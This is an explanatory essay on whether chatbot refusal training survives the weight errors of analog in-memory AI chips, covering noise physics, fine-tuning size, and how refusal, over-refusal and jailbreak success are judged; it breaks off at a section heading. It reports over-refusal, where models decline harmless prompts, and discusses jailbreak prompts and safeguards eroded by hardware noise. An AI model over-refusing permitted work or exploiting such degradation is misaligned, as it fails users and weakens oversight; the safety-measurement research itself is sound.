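# Does refusal training survive the weight errors of analog AI hardware?

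## Analog chips, safety training and the argument for concern

Analog in-memory computing (AIMC) runs neural networks on chips that store the weights as electrical conductances and multiply by them inside the memory array. Engineers pursue it mainly to save energy. But no chip sets a conductance exactly, so the weights on the chip differ slightly from those the developer tested, and some keep changing while the chip is in use.

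Developers train large language models, the networks behind chatbots, to decline harmful requests, and they normally check the result on digital hardware. If small weight errors damaged refusal before anything else, a model on an analog chip could comply with requests that it declined in testing. It would still answer fluently, so users would have little reason to suspect a fault.

### Multiplying inside the memory

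A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, large tables of numbers that training has set. If the inputs are x₁, x₂ and so on, and W is the matrix, each output is a weighted sum:

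yⱼ = x₁W₁ⱼ + x₂W₂ⱼ + x₃W₃ⱼ + …

After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Meta's Llama-3 8B, a mid-sized model with about eight billion weights, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds almost 17 million weights.

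Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most language models today, keep the weights in memory that is separate from the arithmetic units. A GPU has to read the weights from memory again for every new token, unless it serves several users in one pass. Peddie (2026) calculates in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* that a model with 7 billion weights at 8 bits each requires reading about 7 gigabytes per token. Moving this data uses much of the energy.

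An analog chip avoids moving the weights by computing where they are stored. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, a grid of memory devices with wires along its rows and columns. Before the model runs, the chip sets each device's conductance in proportion to one weight. Converters then turn the input numbers into voltages and apply them to the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a device equals voltage times conductance, so each device multiplies an input by a weight. The currents in a column add up in a shared wire. With 0.1 volts across a conductance of 2 microsiemens and 0.2 volts across one of 3, the column carries 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 microamperes. A second set of converters turns that current back into a digital number. All the columns work at once.

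About half of a model's weights are usually negative, but conductances cannot be. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from IBM and Micron that represents negative weights by giving every weight two row wires and two column wires and subtracting one column's current from the other's. Each device that holds a weight is set to one of 16 conductance levels. One multiplication takes 360 nanoseconds.

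Some of a language model's computations don't suit the grid. Büchel and colleagues assume that digital circuits handle the simple nonlinear functions between matrices and the attention computation, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Taner Ozcelik, chief executive of the analog chip company Mythic, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that matrix multiplication is 95% of the problem and that the company needed a digital partner for the rest.

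How much energy analog chips save is less certain than the advertising implies. Most figures for language models come from simulation. *CHIPSMORE* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mixed analog and digital design that ran the model Mistral-7B with up to 27 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU. *Can We Trust LLMs on Memristors?* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a much smaller model and put its energy use on a mathematics test at 0.03 joules on error-free analog hardware, against 1.43 joules on a GPU. At the highest error level tested, the analog figure rose to 2.63 joules because the damaged model gave longer, rambling answers. The saving therefore depends on keeping errors small. In a real product, the surrounding circuits also use energy. Peddie compares the 150 trillion operations per second per watt that the chief executive of EnCharge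 AI, another analog chip company, cites for matrix multiplication alone with about 24 for the company's whole device.

### Who builds analog chips, and what runs on them

As of late 2026, companies building analog chips include IBM, which is working with Micron on the prototype above, and several start-ups. Mythic stores weights in flash memory. Its undated web page, *Accelerate AI Innovation Today*, offers one chip for cameras and drones. The page also lists language models for businesses among Mythic's markets, but gives 2027 as the date for its enterprise processor. EnCharge AI computes with capacitors instead of conductances. It announced its EN100 accelerator in May 2025 but has not reported any shipments, price or language-model benchmark, so Peddie treats the product as not yet in volume production. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that TetraMem has finished designing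 a chip for audio, vision and small language models that holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights. None of these sources describes a chat model running for users on analog chips outside a laboratory, but they cover only part of the industry and might not mention a private trial.

In *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*, Mackin, Rasch and colleagues put the 7.1 million distinct weights of ALBERT, a small model for language-understanding tasks, on one IBM chip. Average accuracy across seven tasks was 1.8% below the digital reference. This is encouraging, but ALBERT is not a chat model and has roughly a thousandth as many weights as Llama-3 8B.

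Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) came closest to running a chat model on analog hardware. In *Beyond Autoregression*, they used a cluster of 16 analog flash chips at universities in Beijing and Hong Kong to perform the matrix multiplications of Llama-3 8B's layers, while digital hardware did everything else. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. Feng and colleagues caution against reading this hybrid measurement as a complete model running on the chips.

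Capacity has been the main obstacle. According to *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), programmable arrays of this type hold at most about a million weights each, and a chip holds fewer than 100 million. At that limit, Llama-3 8B would need more than 80 chips. The IBM and Micron prototype stacks memory in layers and reaches 4.8 million weights per square millimetre. At that density, the same model would fit on about 1,700 square millimetres, the area of a few large processors. It would have needed about 120,000 square millimetres at the density of an earlier phase-change chip in the comparison by Narayanan and colleagues. The prototype itself holds 24 million weights, and its makers demonstrated it on an image classifier. Analog chat models are therefore still a prospect, and the safety question can be settled before anyone depends on them.

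### Safety training and changes to the weights

Developers train a chat model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, and after this stage it will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In safety fine-tuning, which deals with harmful requests, developers show the model such requests paired with suitable refusals, or have people or other models compare its answers and then adjust the weights towards the preferred ones. A refusal is any response in which the model declines to help, with or without an explanation. Many services also add separate filters, but this section is about refusals produced by the model's own weights, the same matrices that encode its grammar and arithmetic.

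Safety training changes a model's weights from W₀ to W₀ + S, where S is the safety weight change. The developer tests the model with weights W₀ + S, but an analog chip runs it with weights W₀ + S + E. Here E is a weight perturbation, which is any difference between the weights that were tested and the weights that run, whatever its cause.

Two common ways to reduce the memory and computation that models need on digital hardware also change the weights. Quantization rounds weights, or the numbers that pass between layers, to a small set of values, such as sixteen at 4 bits. Pruning sets selected weights to zero, often the smallest ones, on the assumption that this will barely affect the model's performance.

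### The argument

The case for expecting refusal to fail early on analog hardware has four premises.

1. Safety training changes the weights only a little, or changes them in only a few places.
2. The errors of analog hardware are at least as large as that change.
3. An error larger than a change erases the change.
4. General abilities, such as writing fluently or doing arithmetic, rest on the weights more widely and so last longer.

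Therefore, as hardware error grows, refusal fails first.

The argument for concern is intuitive, but it relies on several unstated steps that could be wrong. It starts from the fact that safety training comes late and is short compared with pretraining, and concludes that weight errors would erode refusals before they erode the model's other abilities.

Premise 1 joins two claims that need to be separated when the error is random. Suppose the safety change has a total size of 1, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If it is spread evenly over a million weights, each changes by 0.001. If it is concentrated in a hundred weights, each of those changes by 0.1. Suppose the hardware then shifts every one of the million weights by about 0.01. The total error is ten times the size of the safety change in both cases. In each affected weight, however, the error is ten times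 the spread-out change but only a tenth of the concentrated one. Pruning those hundred weights, by contrast, would remove the concentrated change entirely. Finding that refusal depends on few weights would therefore not show that it is fragile on an analog chip.

This also means premise 2 can be true without settling much. Comparing the total size of an error with the total size of S is easy, but it leaves out how the error is distributed across the weights and how it affects the model's outputs.

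Premise 3 is probably the least secure of the four, although it looks like common sense. An analog chip runs W₀ + S + E, which still includes S however large E becomes, so it does not restore the weights from before safety training. For refusal to disappear, the error would have to disturb the model's outputs enough to outweigh the effect of S, or act in the opposite direction to S. A random error is not especially likely to oppose S, though a large enough one will disrupt all of the model's behavior.

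Without premise 4, the argument would imply only a broken model, and a model that cannot form a sentence is little help to anyone with harmful aims. The prediction is worrying because refusal would fail before general ability does. Existing measurements already cast some doubt on that order. When Wu and colleagues raised the simulated error in a model of 600 million weights, its average score on a mathematics benchmark dropped from 51.5% to 11.4%, while its score for following instructions dropped from 57.1% to 39.8%. General abilities evidently decline at different rates, some of them quickly.

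Feng and colleagues offer a partial explanation. An ordinary language model cannot take back a token once it has produced it, so all later tokens build on any mistake. They compared Llama-3 8B with LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in a masked text over many rounds and can leave uncertain words blank until it has more context. LLaDA's accuracy on the same mathematics problems fell from 70.2% to 62.8%, a much smaller loss than Llama's. A long calculation gives errors more chances to do this kind of harm than a refusal, which is often short. On that basis alone, arithmetic should fail before refusal, which is the reverse of what the argument predicts, although the length of an answer is probably not the only factor.

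### What digital studies can and cannot stand in for

Few researchers have measured refusal under analog error, but safety researchers have studied quantization and pruning, which are both in everyday use. Those studies are relevant because quantization and pruning also make the weights that run slightly different from the weights that were tested, and refusal may not survive the difference.

Quantization is directly relevant because analog chips also round values. Their converters limit the precision of inputs and outputs, and the IBM and Micron prototype stores each weight at one of 16 levels, which amounts to 4-bit rounding before any physical error. Narayanan and colleagues found that the total error in the prototype's multiplications was equivalent to using weights of between 3 and 4 bits. If a model's refusals broke down under 4-bit rounding on a digital processor, it would be rash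 to expect them to hold on such a chip.

The survival of refusal training under rounding is weaker evidence that it would survive analog error. Rounding the same weights by the same procedure gives the same model on every device, so a developer can test exactly that model before release. Analog error differs from chip to chip, as Büchel and colleagues stress, and part of it changes with time. A thousand analog chips therefore hold a thousand slightly different models, and one chip passing a safety test does not show that the others would pass. Pruning resembles analog error even less, because it removes weights that an engineer has selected, while analog error changes nearly all of them.

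Büchel and colleagues also found that models trained to work with rounded weights were not very robust to the noise of analog hardware, because they had adapted to one repeatable error. Models they trained with random noise could afterwards tolerate rounding as well. The comparison concerned accuracy in general, not refusal specifically. If refusal behaves the same way, 4-bit rounding is an easier test of it than analog noise.

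## How analog hardware changes a model's weights

Premise 2 of the argument is that analog hardware's errors are at least as large as the change safety training makes to the weights. Checking this requires a figure for the size of each. How long an error lasts and whether engineers can calibrate it away also matter, since a lasting error that calibration removes would pose little threat to refusal.

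Errors enter an analog multiplication at several points. Rahman and Qian (2026), in *Attention Under Attack*, combine them in one equation. With E for the weight perturbation, it reads:

y = R_out((W + E) · R_in(x) + n)

Here x is the list of inputs, R_in and R_out are the rounding by the converters on either side of the array, and n is noise in the output current. Only E changes the weights, but all of the errors affect y, which is the input to the next layer.

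Most published measurements are of phase-change memory. Each cell contains a material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass. Current pulses heat the material to set how much of it is in each state.

### Programming noise

Writing a weight into such a cell takes repeated attempts. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes an IBM chip that applies a pulse, reads the conductance and chooses the next pulse based on how far the conductance is from its target. The chip stops when the gap is smaller than 5 steps of its output converter, or after 30 attempts. If two devices share each weight, the largest weight corresponds to 160 steps, so even a successful write can leave an error of up to about 3% of the largest weight.

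Programming noise is the error left in a stored weight after this procedure. It varies randomly from cell to cell and from chip to chip, but stays fixed until someone rewrites the weight. Writing the same model to the same chip again produces new errors.

The simplest model of it adds Gaussian noise, scaled to the largest weight in some group:

W̃ᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ + γ · max|W| · τᵢⱼ

Each τᵢⱼ is a separate random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and γ sets the noise level. Büchel and colleagues take the maximum over a channel, meaning all the weights that feed one output. Wu and colleagues take it over a tile, a block of 64 by 64 weights. The largest weight appears in the formula because the chip assigns it the largest conductance and scales the others to match. A single unusually large weight therefore makes the whole channel noisier. For example, if the largest weight in a channel is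 0.2 and γ is 0.02, every weight in the channel receives an error of around 0.004, even a weight of 0.002.

Real cells deviate from this model because their noise depends on the stored value. Le Gallo and colleagues measured this by sending 2,048 random input vectors through each core of the chip and working out from the outputs which weights the core must actually hold. Büchel and colleagues fitted a curve to the resulting errors for the version with two devices per weight:

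σ(w) = 2.11 + 0.245w − 0.00306w² + 0.0000123w³

Here w is the size of the weight and σ is the standard deviation of its error, both as percentages of the largest weight. The error is about 2.1% for a weight of zero and 8.3% for the largest weight. Relative to their size, however, small weights have far larger errors. A weight at 5% of the maximum has an error of 3.3%, or about two thirds of its own size, while the error of the largest weight is only a twelfth of its size. This is because the constant term does not shrink with the weight.

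Most weights in a neural network are small, so the floor matters a lot. If 4,096 weights follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, their median magnitude is about 18% of the largest. By the formula above, a weight of that size has an error nearly a third as large as the weight itself.

Ordinary calibration cannot remove programming noise. It gives each output a scale and an offset, which correct errors shared by all the weights in its column. But each output of the 64-core chip adds up 256 weights with unrelated errors, which a single scale and offset cannot correct. Using more devices per weight reduces the noise because their errors partly cancel. According to Büchel and colleagues, going from one device to two reduces it by a factor of roughly √2, but requires a larger chip.

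### Read noise

A stored weight also fluctuates after the chip has written it. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, give a formula that they fitted to phase-change hardware:

σ_read = g · Q(g) · √ln((t + T) / 2T)

In this formula, g is the target conductance, t is the time since programming, and T is the duration of one read, about 250 nanoseconds. Q is 0.0088 at the maximum conductance and rises as the conductance falls, up to a limit of 0.2. The formula gives a fluctuation of about 4% of the stored value after an hour and 5% after a year for a cell at maximum conductance, and 29% after an hour for a cell at 5% of the maximum.

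These fluctuations are random and occur on all timescales from microseconds to months. Rasch and colleagues split them into a slow part, drawn once before each simulated test, and a fast part, drawn again for every multiplication. A slow fluctuation can last through an entire safety test and look like a fixed error, but the error would be different in a test some weeks later. Because of the fast fluctuations, the same chip can produce slightly different scores for the same prompt on two consecutive runs.

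Calibration cannot correct an error that has changed by the next read. Averaging several reads reduces the part of the error that changes this quickly, but Rasch and colleagues note that this takes more time and energy.

### Conductance drift

Once a pulse has melted and cooled part of a phase-change cell, the glassy material continues to settle for years, and its conductance falls. *Phase change memory technology* (2010), a review, describes two explanations, one based on this structural relaxation and the other on electrically active defects in the glass. In either case the decline follows a power law:

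g(t) = g(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Here g(t₀) is the conductance at a reference time t₀ soon after programming, and the drift exponent ν sets how fast the conductance declines. Rasch and colleagues use a t₀ of 20 seconds. In their measurements, the average ν ranges from 0.049 for large conductances to 0.1 for the smallest.

A year is about 1.58 million times 20 seconds. A cell with ν = 0.049 therefore retains 1,580,000^(−0.049), or about 50%, of its conductance after a year, and a cell with ν = 0.1 retains 24%. Most of the loss happens in the first day, after which the first cell retains 66%.

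Even when every weight loses half its value, the part of the loss that all weights share is easy to correct. In global drift compensation, the chip runs a few known inputs right after programming and records the total size of the outputs. Later it runs the same inputs again and multiplies all its results by the ratio of the old total to the new one. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) reports a hardware test in which one such factor per array kept a network's accuracy above 92.6% for a day.

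The correction would be exact only if all cells had the same ν. For large conductances, Rasch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.008 around the average of 0.049. If two cells store the same weight, one with ν = 0.041 and the other with ν = 0.057, the first retains 56% of its conductance after a year and the second 44%. Doubling both restores the average but leaves the first weight 12% too large and the second 11% too small.

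Small conductances drift faster and less evenly than large ones. If every weight is scaled by the factor that restores the large weights, a typical weight stored at 5% of the maximum would be at about 73% of its proper value after a year. *Bayes2IMC* (2024) likewise notes that a uniform correction cannot be exact when the drift rate depends on the stored value. Le Gallo and colleagues saw this effect on the 64-core chip, where the weight error kept growing even with compensation. Rewriting the weights would reset the drift, but it would also introduce new programming noise and return the cells to the period when they drift fastest.

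These numbers don't carry over to other kinds of memory. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model of resistive memory, which stores a weight in the resistance of a thin film. In that model, the average change is upward and grows with the logarithm of time. The spread between cells also grows, so here too the change has a random part that one common factor cannot remove.

### Stuck cells, temperature and wires

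Some cells do not respond to programming and may be stuck at zero, at the maximum or somewhere in between. On 63 of the 64 cores that Le Gallo and colleagues examined, more than 99% of cells could reach both the low and the high conductance required, and on the remaining core 98.4% could. Wu and colleagues give 0.5% as a typical rate of stuck cells. They simulate the fault by flipping bits in the fractional part of a weight. This at most roughly doubles or halves the weight, so a real stuck cell can do more damage than they simulate.

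In *How Do Errors Impact NN Accuracy on Non-Ideal Analog PIM?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues classify stuck cells as a deterministic error, unlike the random errors above. Adjusting an output's scale and offset cannot correct for a single stuck cell, but engineers can locate stuck cells and adjust the other weights to compensate. This requires preparing the model separately for every chip, which Rasch and colleagues consider too slow and expensive for widespread use.

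Errors caused by temperature are the least documented of these. Büchel and colleagues list temperature-dependent changes in conductance among the hardware's problems, but the noise model in their main tests covers only programming noise. Heat should shift the conductance of many cells in the same direction, so rescaling the outputs probably removes much of the effect. Differences in how individual cells respond to heat would still cause errors, which would vary with the chip's workload.

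The wires cause a more predictable error. Because metal has some resistance, the voltage changes along a column, and cells contribute slightly more or less current than they should, depending on their position. The size of the error also depends on the current from all the other cells, which depends on the input. The same input always produces the same error, but no single set of corrected weights can cancel it for all inputs. Reading the cells back during programming corrects only constant differences between columns. Rasch and colleagues note that their approximation can underestimate this effect about fivefold, but they also found that making the effect more than ten times larger barely affected accuracy.

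### Input and output converters

An 8-bit input converter with range β computes

x_rounded = (β/127) · round(127 · clip(x)/β)

where clip(x) cuts off everything beyond −β and β. A narrow range distorts large inputs, while a wide one makes the steps between values coarser. Digital processors can choose a new range for each token, but analog designs normally fix the ranges in advance to save energy. In the design that Büchel and colleagues assume, the output range is also the same for every layer.

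Rounding and clipping are systematic and do not change with time. Calibration can correct a converter whose scale is slightly off or curved, but cannot restore detail lost to rounding. In the model of Rasch and colleagues, the output also has random noise with a standard deviation of about half a converter step.

Sources differ on whether converter errors or weight errors hurt accuracy more. Rasch and colleagues varied each error separately in 11 networks of up to 108 million weights and found the networks most sensitive to noise in the inputs and outputs. On the 64-core chip, Le Gallo and colleagues attributed most of an image classifier's accuracy loss to weight error, while 8-bit rounding added only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. Both findings can be right, because a network may be very sensitive to input and output noise but lose little accuracy to it if good converters keep that noise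 small. Weight error is the relevant one for premise 2.

### How large the weight errors are

Published noise levels are hard to compare because they are percentages of different quantities. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (Li, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) approximates a detailed simulator of phase-change memory with Gaussian noise of 6.7%. If that is a percentage of each weight, the whole weight matrix is off by 6.7%. If it is a percentage of the largest weight, and the largest weight is three standard deviations, as in the paper's smaller model, the matrix is off by 20%.

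The relative error size avoids this ambiguity. It is the norm of the weight error divided by the norm of the weight matrix, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the errors are random and the inputs favor no particular direction, a relative error size of 10% makes the outputs of the multiplication wrong by about 10%. Guo and colleagues found that the accuracy of the networks they tested collapsed completely at a relative error size of 100%.

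The figures in the following table are calculated assuming Gaussian weights. Among 4,096 such weights, the largest is typically 3.8 standard deviations from zero. Noise at 2% of the largest weight is therefore 2% × 3.8 = 7.6% of the standard deviation, which is also the relative error size. This applies both to Wu and colleagues' tiles and to a channel with 4,096 inputs, as in Llama-3 8B.

The typical rounding error is the distance between neighboring levels divided by √12. A group of 64 weights spans a narrower range than a group of 4,096, so its sixteen levels lie closer together. The exact error depends on where the rounding scheme places the levels. Guo and colleagues' formula spreads them over three standard deviations on each side and gives an error of 10.8% at 4 bits.

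| Weight error | Relative error size (calculated) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise at 0.5% of the largest of 4,096 weights | 1.9% |
| Gaussian noise at 2% of the largest of 4,096 weights | 7.6% |
| 4-bit rounding in groups of 64 | 9–11% |
| 4-bit rounding with one scale per channel of 4,096 | 14–16% |
| One year of phase-change drift, after ideal global compensation | about 15% |
| Programming noise of the 64-core chip, one scale per 4,096 weights | about 22% |

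The measured chip noise is thus larger than 4-bit rounding error. This agrees reasonably well with Le Gallo and colleagues, who put the chip's precision between 3-bit and 4-bit weights. Giving every 256 weights their own scale, which suits the chip's cores, would lower the 22% to about 19%.

Real language models may fare somewhat worse than the Gaussian calculation suggests because they contain more extreme weights. Büchel and colleagues applied the chip's noise model to the weights of two chat models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and found average signal-to-noise ratios of 12.0 and 11.7 decibels, which correspond to errors of about a quarter of a weight's size.

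Errors from independent causes partly cancel, so their squares add. Programming noise of 22% and drift of 15% combine to about 27%, not 37%. This is only a rough estimate for a year-old chip, because the two figures come from different generations of phase-change hardware.

The relative error size does not distinguish a few large errors from many small ones. If 0.5% of weights are stuck at zero, it is 7%. If the same number are stuck at the largest value with the correct sign, it is about 22%, as high as from programming noise, even though the other 99.5% of the weights are exactly right.

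### How large the fine-tuning change is

The comparison also requires the size of S, the safety weight change. Published figures usually cover all training after pretraining, including training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compares eight pretrained models with their chat or instruction-following versions. The table compares the average relative change with two of the error levels above.

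| Model | Change after pretraining | 7.6% noise ÷ change | 22% noise ÷ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.6% | 13 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1% | 7 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 5 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 1.7 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.5% | 1.7 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.9% | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 0.7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% | 0.5 | 1.4 |

Another comparison supports this conclusion. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the weights before and after such training in seven pairs of models. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. If the norm stays the same, a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a relative change of 14%, so the weights in those pairs probably changed by no more than that.

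Premise 2 therefore holds for all eight models at the noise level of the 64-core chip, for six at 7.6%, and for only three at 1.9%, the lowest level that Wu and colleagues simulated. The part of the change that concerns refusal is probably smaller than the whole, which would make the premise easier to satisfy. These figures don't show how much smaller, because safety training may overlap with or partly reverse other training.

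The change is also spread widely. Wang found that all 291 weight tensors, the separate arrays that make up the model, differed between the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the relative change was between 4% and 5% in each of its 32 layers. At the level of tensors and layers, there is no small region that engineers could shield from noise to preserve everything the model learned after pretraining.

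Ordinary 8-bit rounding, which people routinely use to run chat models, can also change the weights by more than fine-tuning did. By the same Gaussian calculation, rounding with one scale per channel has a relative error size of about 0.9%, compared with the 0.6% change that turned Mistral-7B-v0.3 into a chat model.

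## What it means for refusal to fail before other abilities

Researchers have to measure behavior to learn whether refusal fails first, because they can't tell from the sizes of the weight errors. They can reach opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on what they count and which other ability they compare with refusal.

### Refusal, over-refusal and coherent text

A badly damaged model can score well on both the harmful-prompt refusal rate and the attack success rate (ASR). The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that can only apologize would score 100%, but it would also decline harmless requests, such as those for recipes. The ASR is the share of harmful requests that a judge rates as fulfilled. A model that produces only nonsense would have an ASR of 0%, the best possible score, because it fulfills no requests.

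Refusal training has survived a weight perturbation only if the model still refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and writes coherent text. If a study reports only one of these, readers can mistake a broken model for a safe one.

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, often ones that resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A common test for it is XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2024), which includes 250 safe prompts. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found that three small chat models partly or fully refused 17% to 26% of these prompts even before any rounding of their weights. The useful measure of damage is therefore the change from a model's own starting rate, and with only 250 prompts, even that change is uncertain by several percentage points.

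One of Kaya's models shows why the definition should include over-refusal. After 4-bit rounding, Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around refusal training), down from 45.0%, and it refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style. The jailbreak result alone would make the model look safer, but the added refusals show that it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its XSTest score barely changed, so testing with XSTest alone would have missed the problem.

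Kaya measured coherence by how much probability a rounded model assigns to the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Most 4-bit versions lost little. In one version of Qwen2.5-3B, the average token became about 11,000 times less probable, so Kaya excluded that version from the analysis. Without such a check, the refusal statistics would have included its replies as if they showed whether refusal training had survived.

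### What the judges count

Someone or something has to label each reply. A keyword judge searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that". A model judge is another language model that reads the request and the reply. Kaya's content judge sorted replies into complying, partly complying, not complying and incoherent. The two methods disagree about some common kinds of reply:

| Reply to a harmful request | Keyword judge | Content judge |
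|---|---|---|
| Declines in standard words | Refusal | Not complying |
| Apologizes, then gives the instructions | Refusal | Complying |
| Changes the subject without declining | No refusal | Not complying |
| Meaningless text | No refusal | Incoherent |

The last row matters most for noise experiments. As a model breaks down, its keyword refusal rate and ASR both fall towards zero, so it looks dangerous by the first measure and safe by the second.

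The gap between keyword and model judges can be larger than the effects under study. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, audited 51 combinations of model and rounding method. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142*, which describes the same audit, reports a gap of more than 20 points in 23 of the 51. For Mistral, the gap was 64 to 71 points at every level of rounding in one file format.

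Model judges also use different criteria. The judge in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) was told to count a safe alternative as a refusal, but not a partial answer or an answer with warnings. Llama Guard, which Kaya used as a second judge, classifies replies as safe or unsafe, and a reply can fulfill a mild request without being unsafe. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAS* that ASR also depends on the prompts and on how the software picks tokens. ASR figures from two studies are therefore rarely comparable, even for the same model.

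Human labels are the usual standard, but they also depend on the rater's choices. In a test designed to weaken refusal, Kaya's content judge labeled 21% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, while Kaya, the only human rater, labeled 38% harmful. Much of the difference came from replies cut off at 128 tokens. Kaya counted a reply if it had clearly begun to help, whereas the judge usually counted it only if it already contained harmful content. 4-bit rounding made the model more compliant in this test, by 6 percentage points according to the judge and 19 according to Kaya.

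### Three meanings of "faster"

Even with agreed labels, "refusal degrades faster than mathematics" can mean that it loses more percentage points, that it loses a larger share of its original score, or that it crosses some threshold at a lower noise level. An invented example shows how these come apart:

| Weight noise | Harmful requests refused | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 50% |
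| Low | 84% | 41% |
| High | 72% | 15% |

Whether refusal fails before mathematics depends on the measure of failure. At low noise, refusal loses more points than mathematics (12 against 9) but a smaller share of its original score (an eighth against almost a fifth). At high noise, mathematics has lost more by both measures. If a developer requires 90% on refusal and 40% on mathematics, refusal falls short first, at the low noise level. If the developer instead requires each to keep half of its original score, only mathematics ever falls short.

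The size of a proportional change also depends on whether the researcher counts refusals or failures to refuse. At low noise, the refusal rate for harmful requests falls by only 12.5%, from 96% to 84%, but the rate of failures quadruples from 4% to 16%. Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing, which yields 25% when there are four options. A fall from 62% to 45% removes 27% of the score but 46% of the part above chance.

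For analog hardware, the most useful definition of failing first is the one based on thresholds. People will only run a model at noise levels where it is still good enough to use, so the question is whether refusal becomes unacceptable within that range. The answer depends on where the thresholds are set, so researchers should state them before running the test.

### The ability chosen for comparison

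Perplexity, the most common check on a compressed model, measures how well the model predicts a reference text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Compared with perplexity, refusal can look very fragile. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the stored results that a model's attention computation reuses from earlier tokens, and left the weights unchanged. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

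But a 3% rise in perplexity does not show that general ability is intact, because perplexity averages over every token in a text, including many that are easy to predict, and can hide large changes at the few tokens that matter. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined a related average, the KL divergence, which measures how far a model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. Across 802 compressed or noisy copies of 19 models, the same small divergence came with about four times as many changed tokens for some combinations of model and text as for others.

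A multiple-choice question is closer to refusal, because the model makes one choice among a few options. Multi-step mathematics is much more demanding. *Precision on Demand* (2026) notes that one wrong number or operator token in a written solution directly changes the answer.

In the simulation by Wu and colleagues, the highest noise level reduced the model's mathematics score by 78% but its instruction-following score by only 30%. If the refusal rate had halved under the same noise, refusal would have failed faster than instruction following but more slowly than mathematics.

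### Decision margins

The margin model explains why abilities differ in this way. A decision margin is how strongly a model prefers the choice it makes over the next best one. For refusal, let m be the score for refusing minus the score for complying, so that the model refuses when m is positive. Suppose that weight errors change the margin by a random amount ε. The decision flips if ε is below −m. If ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, then

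P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. The Gaussian assumption is reasonable for small random weight errors, because thousands of them contribute to each output, and the sum of many independent contributions is roughly Gaussian. For small errors, σ also grows in proportion to the noise.

| Margin divided by σ | Chance of a flip | Chance after the noise doubles |
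|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

A firm refusal can look stable at one noise level and fail noticeably at twice that level. So passing a test at low noise is weak evidence that the refusal will hold at higher noise, unless the tester also measured the margins.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) derives the same formula for refusal. It predicts the share of refusals lost by averaging Φ(−m/σ) over all the prompts the model refused. The average margin is not enough to predict this share. If every prompt has a margin of 3σ, noise breaks 0.13% of the refusals. If half have a margin of 1σ and half have a margin of 5σ, the average is still 3σ, but noise breaks about 8%. Whether refusal is fragile therefore depends mainly on how many harmful prompts the model only just refuses.

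*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that the harmless prompts a model is most likely to refuse lie near the boundary with harmful ones in its internal representations. Random noise can therefore remove some refusals while creating others.

Kaya distinguishes shift, the net change in a rate between two versions of a model, from churn, the share of individual prompts whose outcome changes. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and noise flips 45 of the refusals and 25 of the other 100 replies. The refusal rate falls by 2 percentage points, which is the shift, but the churn is 7%. Churn can be much larger relative to the shift. In a test of 31,275 questions in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026), 436 decisions got worse, but the net change was only six correct answers. Two analog chips with the same refusal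 rate could likewise comply with different harmful requests.

### One decision against a chain of thirty

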